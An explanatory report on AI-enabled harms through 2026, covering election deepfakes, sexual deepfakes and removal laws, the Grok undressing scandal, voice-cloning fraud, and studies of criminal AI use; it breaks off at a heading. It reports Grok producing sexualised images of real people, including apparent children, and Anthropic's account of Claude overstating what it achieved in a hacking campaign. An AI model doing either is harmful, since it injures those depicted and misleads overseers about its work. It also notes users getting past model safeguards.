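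American campaigns used AI openly in the 2026 midterms. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 AI-made political ads by May 2026, with about $20 million spent on them, and at least 164 by 4 September, with just under $80 million spent. Of the ads counted by September, 69 percent had no AI disclaimer. Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the total by November at $187 million, more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 cycle. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

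These totals include all ads made with AI, not just deepfakes, though some of the ads did impersonate opponents. James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, was among the candidates deepfakes targeted most, and he won (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*).

Texas has the country's oldest election deepfake law, but it gave Talarico little protection because it covers only the last 30 days before an election. PolitiFact was already examining AI-made ads against him in June, more than four months before the vote. The Texas Tribune (2026) found the same gap in the primary. Senator John Cornyn posted an unlabelled AI video of a rival, Wesley Hunt, as a "show dog" on 21 January, 41 days before primary day, though that video was too obviously fake to be mistaken for a real recording.

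### Was the fear overstated, or did the warnings work?

Deepfakes had a modest effect either because they were never likely to sway many voters or because warnings, laws and AI companies' safeguards limited the damage.

There is some evidence for the second. OpenAI said that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of the presidential candidates and their running mates in the month before the 2024 election. These refusals are a record of failed attempts, though most were probably jokes. A test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, suggests that a serious forger could have used other tools. In 2024 it asked six voice-cloning tools for false statements in politicians' voices and got convincing clips in 193 of 240 attempts.

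The 2026 midterms are a better test of the laws. If campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much on AI-made ads in 2026 as in the 2024 cycle, they spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. If state laws had caused that restraint, spending should have stayed low as more states passed them. Instead, spending rose sharply while the number of states with such laws grew from about 20 to more than 30. The laws therefore can't be the reason 2024 was quiet, though many of them only require a label and were never meant to stop the ads.

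Experiments favour the first explanation. In one by Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger, a deepfake video of an invented political scandal was no more convincing than the same story in text or audio. Research on campaign advertising also finds very small effects on how people vote. So voters seem to have been hard to persuade, and the preparation had little to do with it. The case for preparation is stronger for fakes that give false voting instructions, like Kramer's, because they can keep people from voting without changing whom they support.

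### The four tests

DARPA correctly expected convincing forgeries to become cheap and common. But readiness was poor, since the free tools failed on fakes from 2024 and DARPA's were still being brought to market in 2025. Detectors helped investigators identify the software behind the New Hampshire call, but none of the counts includes an election that a detector changed. Detectors cost little by the standards of defence research. Facebook put more than $10 million into its challenge, a small sum for what researchers learned about hidden test sets. Much of the work on detectors also applies to fraud and to evidence in court.

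The forecast behind the election laws was right about the form of the deception but, so far, wrong about its scale. The expected culprits were anonymous forgers and foreign governments, but the big spenders of 2026 were American campaigns and their allies, who openly identified themselves. The 2019 laws were in place in time but applied only for 30 or 60 days before a vote, and courts repeatedly ruled against the broader laws that followed. There is no good evidence that any of these laws changed an outcome. A jury acquitted the one prominent American defendant, whom prosecutors had charged under older laws.

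The laws cost little money apart from legal fees, though a state that loses in court may have to pay both sides' fees. The greater harm was to speech. Kohls and other satirists had to go to court to publish jokes about politicians, and people less willing to sue may have kept quiet. Public warnings about deepfakes also did harm. In two survey experiments published in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow warned people about deepfakes and then showed them political videos. The warnings didn't make people better at spotting fakes, but made them more likely to disbelieve real videos.

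## Sexual deepfakes and voice-cloning fraud, 2017 to 2026

While legislators worried about elections, people were already using deepfakes to make pornography of women without their consent. The Reddit forum that gave deepfakes their name opened for that purpose on 2 November 2017. Reddit closed it on 7 February 2018, but by then the software was public.

In *The State of Deepfakes*, Ajder, Patrini and colleagues (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost twice as many as seven months earlier. They worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam firm that sold detection tools. Ninety-six percent of the videos were pornographic. On the largest sites, every person shown was a woman, and nearly all were actresses or musicians. Four of those sites together had drawn more than 134 million views.

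The 96 percent figure mostly describes fakes that were labeled as deepfakes, though people often quote it as a measure of harm. The count came from searching for the word "deepfake" and going through sites devoted to such videos, so it would have missed most forgeries meant to fool voters or a bank clerk, which wouldn't carry the label. It also left out still pictures and anything sent privately, and so missed much of the sexual abuse. But it did establish that hundreds of women had already been victims when election deepfakes were still mostly a forecast.

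The tools were also getting easier to use. DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude, launched on 23 June 2019, and its website had about 95,000 users that month. The makers withdrew it within days of a critical article. Others repackaged the software, and new services soon sold fake nudes from $1 a picture.

### Where official effort went in 2019

"The debate is all about the politics or fraud," Ajder complained that October in Tech Times (2019). This was a fair description of federal spending. DARPA was paying for detectors, which do little for the victim of a sexual deepfake. She already knows the video is fake, and viewers usually do too, but it still humiliates her. A detector can help a website find such videos, but this helps her only if its operator is willing or required to remove them.

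State legislatures divided their attention more evenly between election and sexual deepfakes. In 2019, Texas passed a law on election deepfakes, Virginia passed one on sexual deepfakes, and California passed one of each, as Tech Brew (2019) reported that October.

### Extending the laws on intimate images

Virginia had banned maliciously sharing nude pictures to coerce, harass or intimidate since 2014. From 1 July 2019 the ban also covered pictures created or altered to show a real, recognisable person. The penalty is up to 12 months in jail and a $2,500 fine. The amendment needed no new regulator or definition of AI. Other states followed over the next few years, and 48 of the 50 now have their own laws, according to *Deepfake Nudes* (2026), a page from CaraComp, a company that sells face recognition.

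England and Wales had a similar law from 2015, but it expressly excluded pictures that were sexual only because someone had altered them. Sharing a picture of a former girlfriend's face on someone else's naked body was therefore not a crime under that law. The Online Safety Act 2023 made sharing such fakes an offence from 31 January 2024. A 2025 act also made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The government brought that offence into force in February 2026, after the Grok scandal described below.

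### AI-made images of child abuse

British law on child abuse images was much better prepared. Since 1994 it has covered "pseudo-photographs", meaning computer-made images that look like photographs of children. Parliament wrote the rule with the image-editing software of the time in mind, and it needed no change to cover AI. In October 2024 a court in Bolton jailed Hugh Nelson for 18 years for offences that included using AI software to turn ordinary photographs of real children into abuse images.

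American law is less complete. Federal law bans sexual images made by altering a picture of an identifiable child. But in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-made images that involved no real child, so prosecutors must rely on obscenity law for those. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing wholly AI-made images at home, because an older ruling protects private possession of obscene material. He let the charges of producing and distributing them stand, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

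The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them removed, identified 13 AI-made videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025.

Older British law covered abuse images but not the AI models trained to make them. In February 2025 the government proposed making it a crime to possess, create or distribute such a model, with up to five years in prison. That November it also proposed letting authorised testers check whether ordinary AI models could produce abuse images. Without that permission, developers who ran such tests risked breaking the law by creating the images.

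### The Take It Down Act

The main American response is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. Its criminal part bans "knowingly publishing" intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Offenders face up to two years in prison if the person shown is an adult and three if the person is a child.

The rest of the act covers websites and apps where users post content. They had a year to set up a way for people to report such images, and since 19 May 2026 they have had to remove a reported image and any identical copies within 48 hours. Cases like that of Elliston Berry, a Texas schoolgirl, explain the deadline. A classmate spread fake nudes of her in 2023, and Snapchat removed them only after about nine months, when a senator's office intervened.

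Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists what a valid request must contain:

- a signature from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that nobody consented
- contact details.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. It wrote to major platforms on 11 May to remind them of the duty, according to National Law Review, and opened a complaints site when the duty took effect (FTC (2026)). The next day it announced warning letters to 12 companies offering "nudify" tools, which do what DeepNude did. Without making a formal finding, the FTC told the companies that they appeared to have no process for removing images and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

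A nudify company could comply with those letters by adding a complaints form, because the act doesn't ban the tools. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which asks victims to report platforms that miss the 48-hour limit. The FTC's enforcement on record consists of letters, advice and a complaints site, though six months is not long for a case against a large company. The Justice Department went further against publishers in June, when it seized websites that carried fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

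### Grok, December 2025 to December 2026

The hardest test of these rules came from a large company's own product, the Grok chatbot built into the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs posted on X, and it published the results in its replies. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok between 25 December and 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. More than half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people looked like women.

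Some of the people depicted were children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok produced at least 23,000 child abuse images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate projected that figure from a sample of sexualised images that appeared to show children, so "at least" is too firm. Not all of the images would meet the legal definition of child abuse material, but the scale was still enormous.

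| Authority | Power used | First formal step | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocking the service | About 10 January | Both restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards |
| Ofcom, the British communications regulator | Online Safety Act | 12 January | No decision |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | 26 January | No decision |

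X acted before any regulator had finished. It first limited the image tools to paying users, and around 15 January it said Grok would stop undressing real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that the laws mattered, since X promised to change the product only where a law required it. But X also faced public anger, two national blocks and the threat of more, so the laws can't fully explain the change. The fix was also incomplete, as Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from Grok in February, even after telling it that the people shown had not consented.

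Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Britain's technology minister, Liz Kendall, raised the possibility of a block in January 2026 (Fortune (2026)). However, the Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* reported that Ofcom could therefore investigate X but not xAI, the company that makes Grok.

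Ofcom's case page, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), shows that by 14 October the regulator had identified a fault, unrelated to Grok, that let some accounts see pornography on X without proving their age. X had fixed it, and Ofcom then set aside the part of the case about children seeing harmful content to concentrate on illegal images. By then, nine months into the investigation, it had not issued even a provisional finding.

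The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X had filed three of these assessments without mentioning Grok, and that one of them classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". An earlier Commission case against X took two years and ended in December 2025 with a €120 million fine for breaches unrelated to Grok. At that pace, a decision on Grok would come in early 2028.

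Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems built to make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026), which addresses general-purpose products like Grok. The British government had planned a ban on nudification tools before the scandal, but Burton's *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes* noted doubts about whether it would reach a chatbot with many other uses.

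### Cloned bosses, from 2019 to Arup

The forecasts about fraud were nearly as early. In March 2019 the head of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary because he thought he was on the phone with his boss at the German parent company. The firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, said that criminals had cloned the boss's voice, including his accent. Articles still cite this as the first deepfake fraud, but the caller could also have been a good mimic. Ajder and colleagues noted that nobody had released a recording or other proof that the voice was synthetic.

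In one of the best-known deepfake frauds, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message in January 2024, supposedly from the chief financial officer, about a secret transaction. He suspected a scam until he joined a video call in which the finance chief and several colleagues seemed to be present. He made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only when he checked with head office. Hong Kong police said the criminals had prepared the video in advance from public footage, so the people on screen could not have had a conversation with him.

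A Ferrari executive avoided a similar fraud that July. A caller who sounded like the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asked for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

### What the fraud figures can show

The FBI began counting AI-related complaints separately in 2025. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre, recorded 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses reported that year.

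| Type of fraud | Reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise, including fake bosses | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

Investment scams, in which criminals use chatbots to write to thousands of people at once or fake celebrity videos to advertise a scheme, made up 71 percent of the AI-related losses. "Distress" scams, in which a criminal uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative in trouble, attracted the most warnings but account for very little of the recorded loss, at a little over $5 million. A single theft can also distort the figures for a small category. The Arup loss was nearly as large as all the AI-related business losses the FBI recorded in 2025.

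The FBI's figures are probably far too low, because many victims never learn that they were talking to a machine. If AI played a part in a third of investment fraud, the AI total would be about three and a half times as large. The figures could also include some fraud that didn't use AI, because the FBI tags complaints that mention AI, and those might include victims of fake "AI trading" schemes run entirely by people. The tagging also looks inconsistent, since the report has two totals for AI-related losses involving cryptocurrency, $659 million in one chapter and $742 million in another.

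None of this shows a trend, because there are no figures for earlier years. It also doesn't show how much of the money criminals would have stolen without AI. Other countries' figures help little. UK Finance, the British banking trade body, sorts its fraud losses by type of scam, not by technology, and Europol's 2025 assessment of organised crime describes AI fraud but doesn't count it.

### Safeguards that already existed

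| Safeguard | In use from | Effect on a cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | Long before 2017 | Stops the fraud if staff do it |
| Voice recognition in place of a bank password | About 2016 | A clone may defeat it |
| FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen transfers | 2018 | Can recover money afterwards |
| Check that the name matches the account (Britain) | 2020 | Warns the payer that the account is someone else's |
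| Signed caller numbers (United States) | 2021 | Exposes a false number, not a false voice |
| Compulsory refunds from banks (Britain) | October 2024 | Repays most individuals, up to £85,000 |

Banks and regulators created these safeguards to deal with ordinary payment fraud, false caller numbers and forgotten passwords, not deepfakes. Most of them still work against a cloned voice because they check something other than the voice, such as the account, the phone number or whether the real boss remembers making the call. The Arup employee called head office only after transferring $25 million, and calling first would have prevented the loss.

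Voice recognition is the exception. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used a clone of his own voice to pass Lloyds Bank's voice check. Criminals could already imitate voices in 2016, but banks had assumed that imitating them well enough to pass such checks would stay difficult.

Britain's refund rule may do the most against fraud in the long run, because the sending and receiving banks must share the cost of refunds, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule doesn't cover transfers abroad or companies of Arup's size.

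Regulators have been slower to deal with advertising, where many investment scams begin. On 3 December 2026, in a case opened in April 2024, the European Commission provisionally found that Meta had not done enough about scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI fakes of public figures. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests that Meta verify its advertisers' identities. This would be a natural place for checks, since every advertiser has to buy from the platform. In the United States, the FTC asked for comments in September 2026 on whether its impersonation rule should address how platforms target such adverts, according to Newsroom America.

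### Objections to the new laws

Digital rights groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned before the Take It Down Act passed that people would use it to remove lawful material. The act has no penalty for a false request, and it protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith but not those that leave up images they should have removed. A cautious company with 48 hours to decide will therefore delete the image. Trump strengthened the critics' case in March 2025 when he told Congress that he would use the law himself, because "nobody gets treated worse than I do online".

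Each request needs a signature and a statement of good faith. Wrongly deleting most pictures does less harm than leaving a fake nude online, though this is less true of news photographs and satire. Congress could prevent many wrongful deletions by penalising people who knowingly make false requests, as copyright law already does.

The act also requires reasonable efforts to find identical copies, and Orrick notes that it is unclear how much effort is reasonable. The FTC recommends hashing, in which a platform computes a short code from a removed image and blocks uploads that produce the same code. Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn* (2025), by the legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn, describes a risk of requiring platforms to scan more broadly. American courts accept evidence from platforms' scans for child abuse images because the companies scan voluntarily. If the government orders the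 scans, defendants can argue that they were warrantless searches. The article criticizes an FTC settlement with a pornography company, and the Take It Down Act requires no general scanning, but lawmakers who want to strengthen it by adding such a requirement will face the same problem.

Bans on tools raise harder free speech questions. In July 2026 xAI sued to block Minnesota's new ban on nudification technology. Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for xAI or the apps but thinks the law is so broad that it is clearly unconstitutional. The EU's test of reasonable safety measures seems more workable, because it assesses what a company did to prevent abuse without banning every tool that someone could misuse.

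Victims complain mainly that they have to find the images, identify each site and file each request themselves, and a cropped copy may not count as identical. Ofcom has moved some of that work to the companies. In September 2026 it warned platforms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading (Ofcom, 2026).

Vergnolle doubts that more legislation will help while regulators leave existing rules unenforced. She is right about the delays, but the Grok case also exposed gaps in the law, such as xAI falling outside the British investigation. Ofcom's earlier enforcement showed a similar gap. By January 2026 it had issued six fines under the Online Safety Act, according to Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026). It fined one nudification site for failing to check its visitors' ages rather than for the harm to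 the people pictured.

### Would older laws have been enough?

Existing laws mostly covered voice-cloning fraud, because lying to get money is a crime whether or not the voice is cloned. Police struggle because the criminals are often abroad and the money moves within hours, and a law against voice cloning wouldn't change either.

Extending existing laws in 2018 would have covered much of the harm from sexual deepfakes. Virginia extended its law with an amendment, and England and Wales could have done the same by removing an exclusion from theirs. Instead, the British government asked the Law Commission, its law reform adviser, to review the subject in 2019. The commission reported in 2022, and the change took effect in 2024. The review produced a better law, but deepfake victims had little protection in the meantime.

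Extending the law earlier would still have left gaps. Virginia's offence requires an intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, so it may not cover a hobbyist who posts fake videos of an actress for other fans. State laws also punish the person who uploads an image, but Section 230 leaves them little power over the website, so only Congress could require removal. It would have been sensible to amend the criminal law at once and spend longer on the duties for platforms and toolmakers, which are harder to write.

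### The four tests

Sexual deepfakes stopped being a speculative harm within weeks of the first Reddit posts. Officials who spent the next two years on election fakes were preparing for a future problem while sexual deepfakes were already spreading. Forecasters correctly predicted that AI would be used for fraud, but most of their warnings were about scammers imitating bosses and relatives, which has so far cost victims far less than AI-assisted investment scams.

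The laws on sexual deepfakes mostly came late. After deepfakes appeared, the first US state amendment took 20 months, the British sharing offence more than six years, and the American duty to remove images eight and a half. Child abuse images in Britain were the exception, because a 23-year-old rule already covered them. Banks had useful safeguards against fraud, though almost none of these were early preparation in the strict sense.

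There is little evidence about outcomes. No study compares places with and without these laws, and the removal duty is too new to judge. Under pressure that included the threat of legal action, X took about three weeks to remove a Grok capability that millions of people had been able to use for free. Regulators could apply that pressure because Grok runs on one company's computers, whereas nobody could do the same to DeepNude once people had copies.

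Amending old offences had almost no downside, but the removal duty may lead platforms to delete lawful pictures. The FTC's complaints site is unlikely to reveal these deletions, because it invites complaints about platforms that fail to act on valid requests or have no process for making them.

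## AI-enabled crime: what was forecast and what has been recorded, 2018 to 2026

Besides deepfakes, researchers and police have forecast since 2018 that AI would write convincing scam messages, find weaknesses in software, break into computers and steer weapons. Some of this has happened, but the evidence conflicts on how much. A large study of criminal forums found that AI had changed hacking little by mid-2026, while AI companies have reported break-ins carried out mostly by their own models.

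### The 2018 forecast

The best-known early forecast is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), by 26 researchers at Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere who held a workshop in February 2017. The paper looked about five years ahead and reasoned from general features of AI. Once a program can do a task, it can do so thousands of times with little extra effort, copies spread quickly, and whoever runs it can stay far from the victim. The paper forecast that familiar attacks would become more common, that new ones would appear, and that attacks would be better targeted and harder to trace.

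The main example in the forecast was phishing, in which a scammer poses as someone trustworthy to get passwords or money. Suppose a generic message fools one person in 10,000, while a message based on research into the victim fools one in 20 but takes an hour to write. In a ten-hour day, a scammer could send 10,000 generic messages and expect one victim, or write ten researched ones and expect half a victim, so generic messages pay better. If a program can write 10,000 researched messages in a day, the scammer can expect 500 victims.

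Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that had used AI. They cited demonstrations by security researchers and a survey at the Black Hat security conference, where 62 percent of respondents expected such attacks within a year. They also wrote short fictional scenarios as illustrations, not predictions. In one, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a German ministry and kills the finance minister. In another, criminals use AI-found software flaws to lock tens of millions of people out of their phones and laptops.

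The five-year forecast period ended in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. By then criminals had probably begun cloning voices, but nobody had publicly documented a computer break-in run largely by AI. The first well-described cases came in 2025, so the forecast about hacking was broadly right but about two and a half years early. The forecast bombing by a robot has not happened.

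### The 2020 ranking of 20 crimes

In February 2019, University College London (UCL) ran a more systematic exercise looking 15 years ahead. It brought together 14 academics, ten people from police, defence and government, and seven from companies. Small groups ranked possible crimes by placing them on a grid with most squares in the middle and one at each end, so they had to pick out the extremes. They filled in separate grids for harm, criminal profit, feasibility and how hard the crime would be to stop.

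The organisers scored each column from −3 to +3. They added feasibility to difficulty of stopping, added harm to profit, and took the lower of the two sums as the crime's severity. A crime that scored 3 for harm and 2 for profit, but −2 for feasibility and 1 for difficulty of stopping, would get −1, not 5. The method keeps spectacular but impractical crimes from dominating the list, though the weights are arbitrary and the organisers called the result only broadly indicative.

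UCL's announcement of the results, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), urged policymakers to act before new "crime harvests" (Pease's term). The table compares the 20 crimes with what has happened since. The assessments are rough because nobody counts most of these crimes by the method used to commit them.

| UCL's concern | Crime | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
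| High | Audio or video impersonation | Common, in fraud and sexual abuse |
| High | Driverless vehicles as weapons | No known case |
| High | Tailored phishing | Common |
| High | Disrupting AI-controlled systems | Some cases, mostly of hijacking |
| High | Large-scale blackmail | Some cases, including one offender who extorted at least 17 organisations |
| High | AI-written fake news | Common, with little measured effect on votes |
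| Medium | Criminal use of military robots | No known case |
| Medium | Selling fake AI products | Some cases; American prosecutors charged a shopping app's founder in 2025 |
| Medium | Poisoning the data AI learns from | Some attempts to sway what chatbots tell people |
| Medium | Cyberattacks run by AI | Some cases since 2025 |
| Medium | Autonomous attack drones | No known case outside war |
| Medium | Shutting people out of online services | No clear case involving AI |
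| Medium | Tricking face recognition | Some cases, including deepfakes that passed identity checks in Hong Kong |
| Medium | Crashing markets with automated trades | No known case |
| Low | Gaming search and recommendation systems | Common |
| Low | Burglar robots | No known case |
| Low | Evading AI detection | Common against websites' filters |
| Low | Fake reviews | Common |
| Low | AI-assisted stalking | Some cases; a Massachusetts man pleaded guilty in 2025 |
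| Low | Forged art and music | Some cases, including AI songs sold as leaked Frank Ocean tracks |

Six of the crimes are now common, three from the top group and three from the bottom. The ranking was therefore a poor guide to frequency, but the panel was ranking severity, and fake reviews are a minor crime however common they are. Another six have no clear case, and four of those require a moving machine (a car, military robot, drone or burglar robot). These crimes may still occur, since the panel's 15-year period runs to 2034.

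The worst fault of the list of 20 crimes was that it left out the making of fake sexual images, although these made up nearly all the labelled deepfakes that researchers counted online in 2019. The panel tended to rate crimes against one person at a time as less serious than crimes that could reach thousands, and it put stalking near the bottom for that reason. AI then made abusing individuals so easy that it happened to thousands of people.

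### Who was supposed to benefit

At the end of March 2023, Europol, the EU's police agency, published its first assessment of ChatGPT. eucrim's *The Impact of ChatGPT on Law Enforcement* explains that the agency held workshops where experts tested how criminals might use the chatbot. Europol thought its ability to generate code would be especially useful to criminals who couldn't program. In March 2025, the agency warned that autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks controlled entirely by AI.

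In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) tested the 2023 warning's claim about who gains from AI. They used a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years.

The researchers searched the archive for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding", which means having AI write software from plain-language requests. They kept whole threads, so that replies stayed in context, and dropped any that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. This left 97,895 threads up to 10 December 2025. Software then grouped the threads into 122 subjects. Eleven of these were about AI, and none of the eleven reached 100 threads in any month.

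The researchers also read 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the subjects, and a language model running on their own computers picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI coding. About a fifth of the model's picks were irrelevant, and the rest make up only about 2 percent of the whole sample. Hughes and colleagues warn that the model's picks alone would have been misleading, because it found long discussions of coding but missed the more ordinary uses of AI that appeared in the random samples. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

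### What forum users did with AI

Criminals often discussed AI but got little technical help from it. Sellers advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, and many users asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that these products taught beginners to hack. The people behind one much-publicised product admitted that it was only a chatbot with its restrictions removed. Experienced programmers saved time on routine code. Beginners did better with the ready-made scripts that forums had offered for years. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software flaw.

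This is roughly the reverse of what Europol expected in 2023. Hughes and colleagues suggest the reason is that coding skill was never the main obstacle. Most online crime already relies on tools made by someone else, and the hard parts are finding victims, avoiding detection and getting the money out.

AI made more difference to the businesses that were already automated. People used it to fill websites with text that would attract advertising money, to run social media bots, and to chat with the victims of romance scams. It also helped them vary their bots' output so that it looked less automated. Many of these schemes earned little, perhaps a few hundred dollars a week, and most still needed a lot of human work. Some were doing worse than before. Website spammers complained that Google's AI summaries had taken their visitors, and some romance scammers thought they were losing victims to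 companion chatbots.

The safeguards that AI companies build into their models seem to have helped. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around them stopped working within days or a week. Determined users could still get around the safeguards, but the extra effort made it harder to build a large business on methods that might soon fail. These complaints are some of the best evidence that a preparation against AI-enabled crime has worked, though they don't measure crime itself.

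The researchers later extended the sample to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads. It gained about 77,000 threads in seven months, or roughly 11,000 a month, compared with 2,600 a month before. Some of the rise may be noise, because the search words included common ones like "model". From January, forum users widely adopted Anthropic's Claude models for coding, as ordinary programmers did. The researchers still found that only people with expertise got much out of them. Many users announced a finished AI-built project and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

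Hughes and colleagues described two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science-fiction series, one person buys a package of AI agents that does the work of a gang. In "vibercrime", criminals adopt coding assistants piecemeal and their businesses stay much the same. The researchers found mostly evidence of vibercrime, and their main advice to police and policymakers was "don't panic".

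How far to trust that advice depends partly on how recent the evidence is. The main sample covers the period from ChatGPT's first version to models such as Claude 4 and GPT-5, which came out in mid-2025. For 2026 the researchers closely read only 575 threads, and their data end in July. The data therefore don't cover Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which were released in November and were among the strongest public models in December 2026.

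The sample also leaves out invitation-only groups. The researchers argue that if skilled criminals had found something that worked, a market in tools and advice would have reached the open forums. An earlier study of 160 forum threads, by Benoît Dupont and colleagues, also found little successful use of specialised criminal AI. But Hughes and colleagues report that when users asked for some kinds of automated tool, others told them to use mainstream companies' agents instead. Criminals have less need for a black market when they can rent such tools legally, so the absence of one is weaker evidence of low criminal use than it seems.

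### Break-ins that AI companies have reported

AI companies can see some of what their customers do, including people who never post on a forum. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one offender had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies, and to threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The report also described a seller of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, who seemed unable to write it without AI. This seller is a single counterexample to the forum findings about beginners.

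*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, which Anthropic published in November 2025, described a more serious case. The company said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. It estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. In January 2025 Google said that state hackers mostly used its Gemini model to work faster on familiar tasks, but in November it described malicious software that queried a language model while running.

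Outside researchers doubted that the Claude campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic said. Hughes and colleagues cite a critical article that pointed to the campaign's high failure rate, and note that the group was mostly automating the use of existing tools. Anthropic said that Claude had sometimes overstated what it had achieved. Outsiders can't examine the company's records, and a company that publishes this kind of report is advertising its monitoring as well as admitting a failure.

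These objections weaken the case that the campaign was new more than the case that it was important. A group that can try 30 targets with a handful of staff has gained something, even if it uses ordinary tools and most attempts fail. The 2018 report predicted this effect. The companies choose which cases to publish and don't say how many suspicious accounts they examined, so their reports show that such attacks happen but not how common they are.

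### Europol's 2026 assessment

Police see only the victims and suspects who come to their attention. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) draws mainly on investigations it supported in 2025. It describes fraudsters who use AI to write call-centre scripts, imitate bank staff and personalise messages in languages they don't speak. Voice bots now make the first call in some schemes and pass promising victims to a person. Europol also counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and thought AI coding tools and leaked older code helped make new ones easy to start.

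Much of this agrees with the forum study, which also found the clearest gains in fraud and automation. The assessment also shows how much large-scale fraud still depends on equipment, since scammers who use AI to write messages still need accounts to send them from. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who ran 1,200 devices holding 40,000 SIM cards, which customers had used to open more than 49 million online accounts.

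Europol contradicts itself on AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. It calls them "a developing driver for crime" in its chapter on fraud, but states in its closing chapter that criminals have already begun using agents that can run whole criminal operations with little or no human involvement. It names no case to support this. The fraud chapter is safer to rely on because it is closer to the investigations. Europol also uses the assessment to argue for more investment in police AI and easier access to data, which gives it a reason to stress the threat.

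### The surge in software flaws

AI has changed how people look for software flaws. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded worldwide by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security (2026).

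Most of these discoveries came from people trying to protect software. VulnCheck found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent, but the total number of flaws has doubled. That share means about 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000, compared with 700 or fewer out of the 2025 total. If attackers had gained nothing, the share would have halved. They seem to have kept pace with the growth in discoveries, although the figures don't show whether they used AI.

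Fixing software flaws is slower than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that VulnCheck had reviewed a public list of flaws found by Anthropic's AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4 percent of the total was marked as fixed, though some fixes may not have been recorded on the list. Anyone who independently finds a flaw that remains unfixed can still exploit it.

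### The Binance theft

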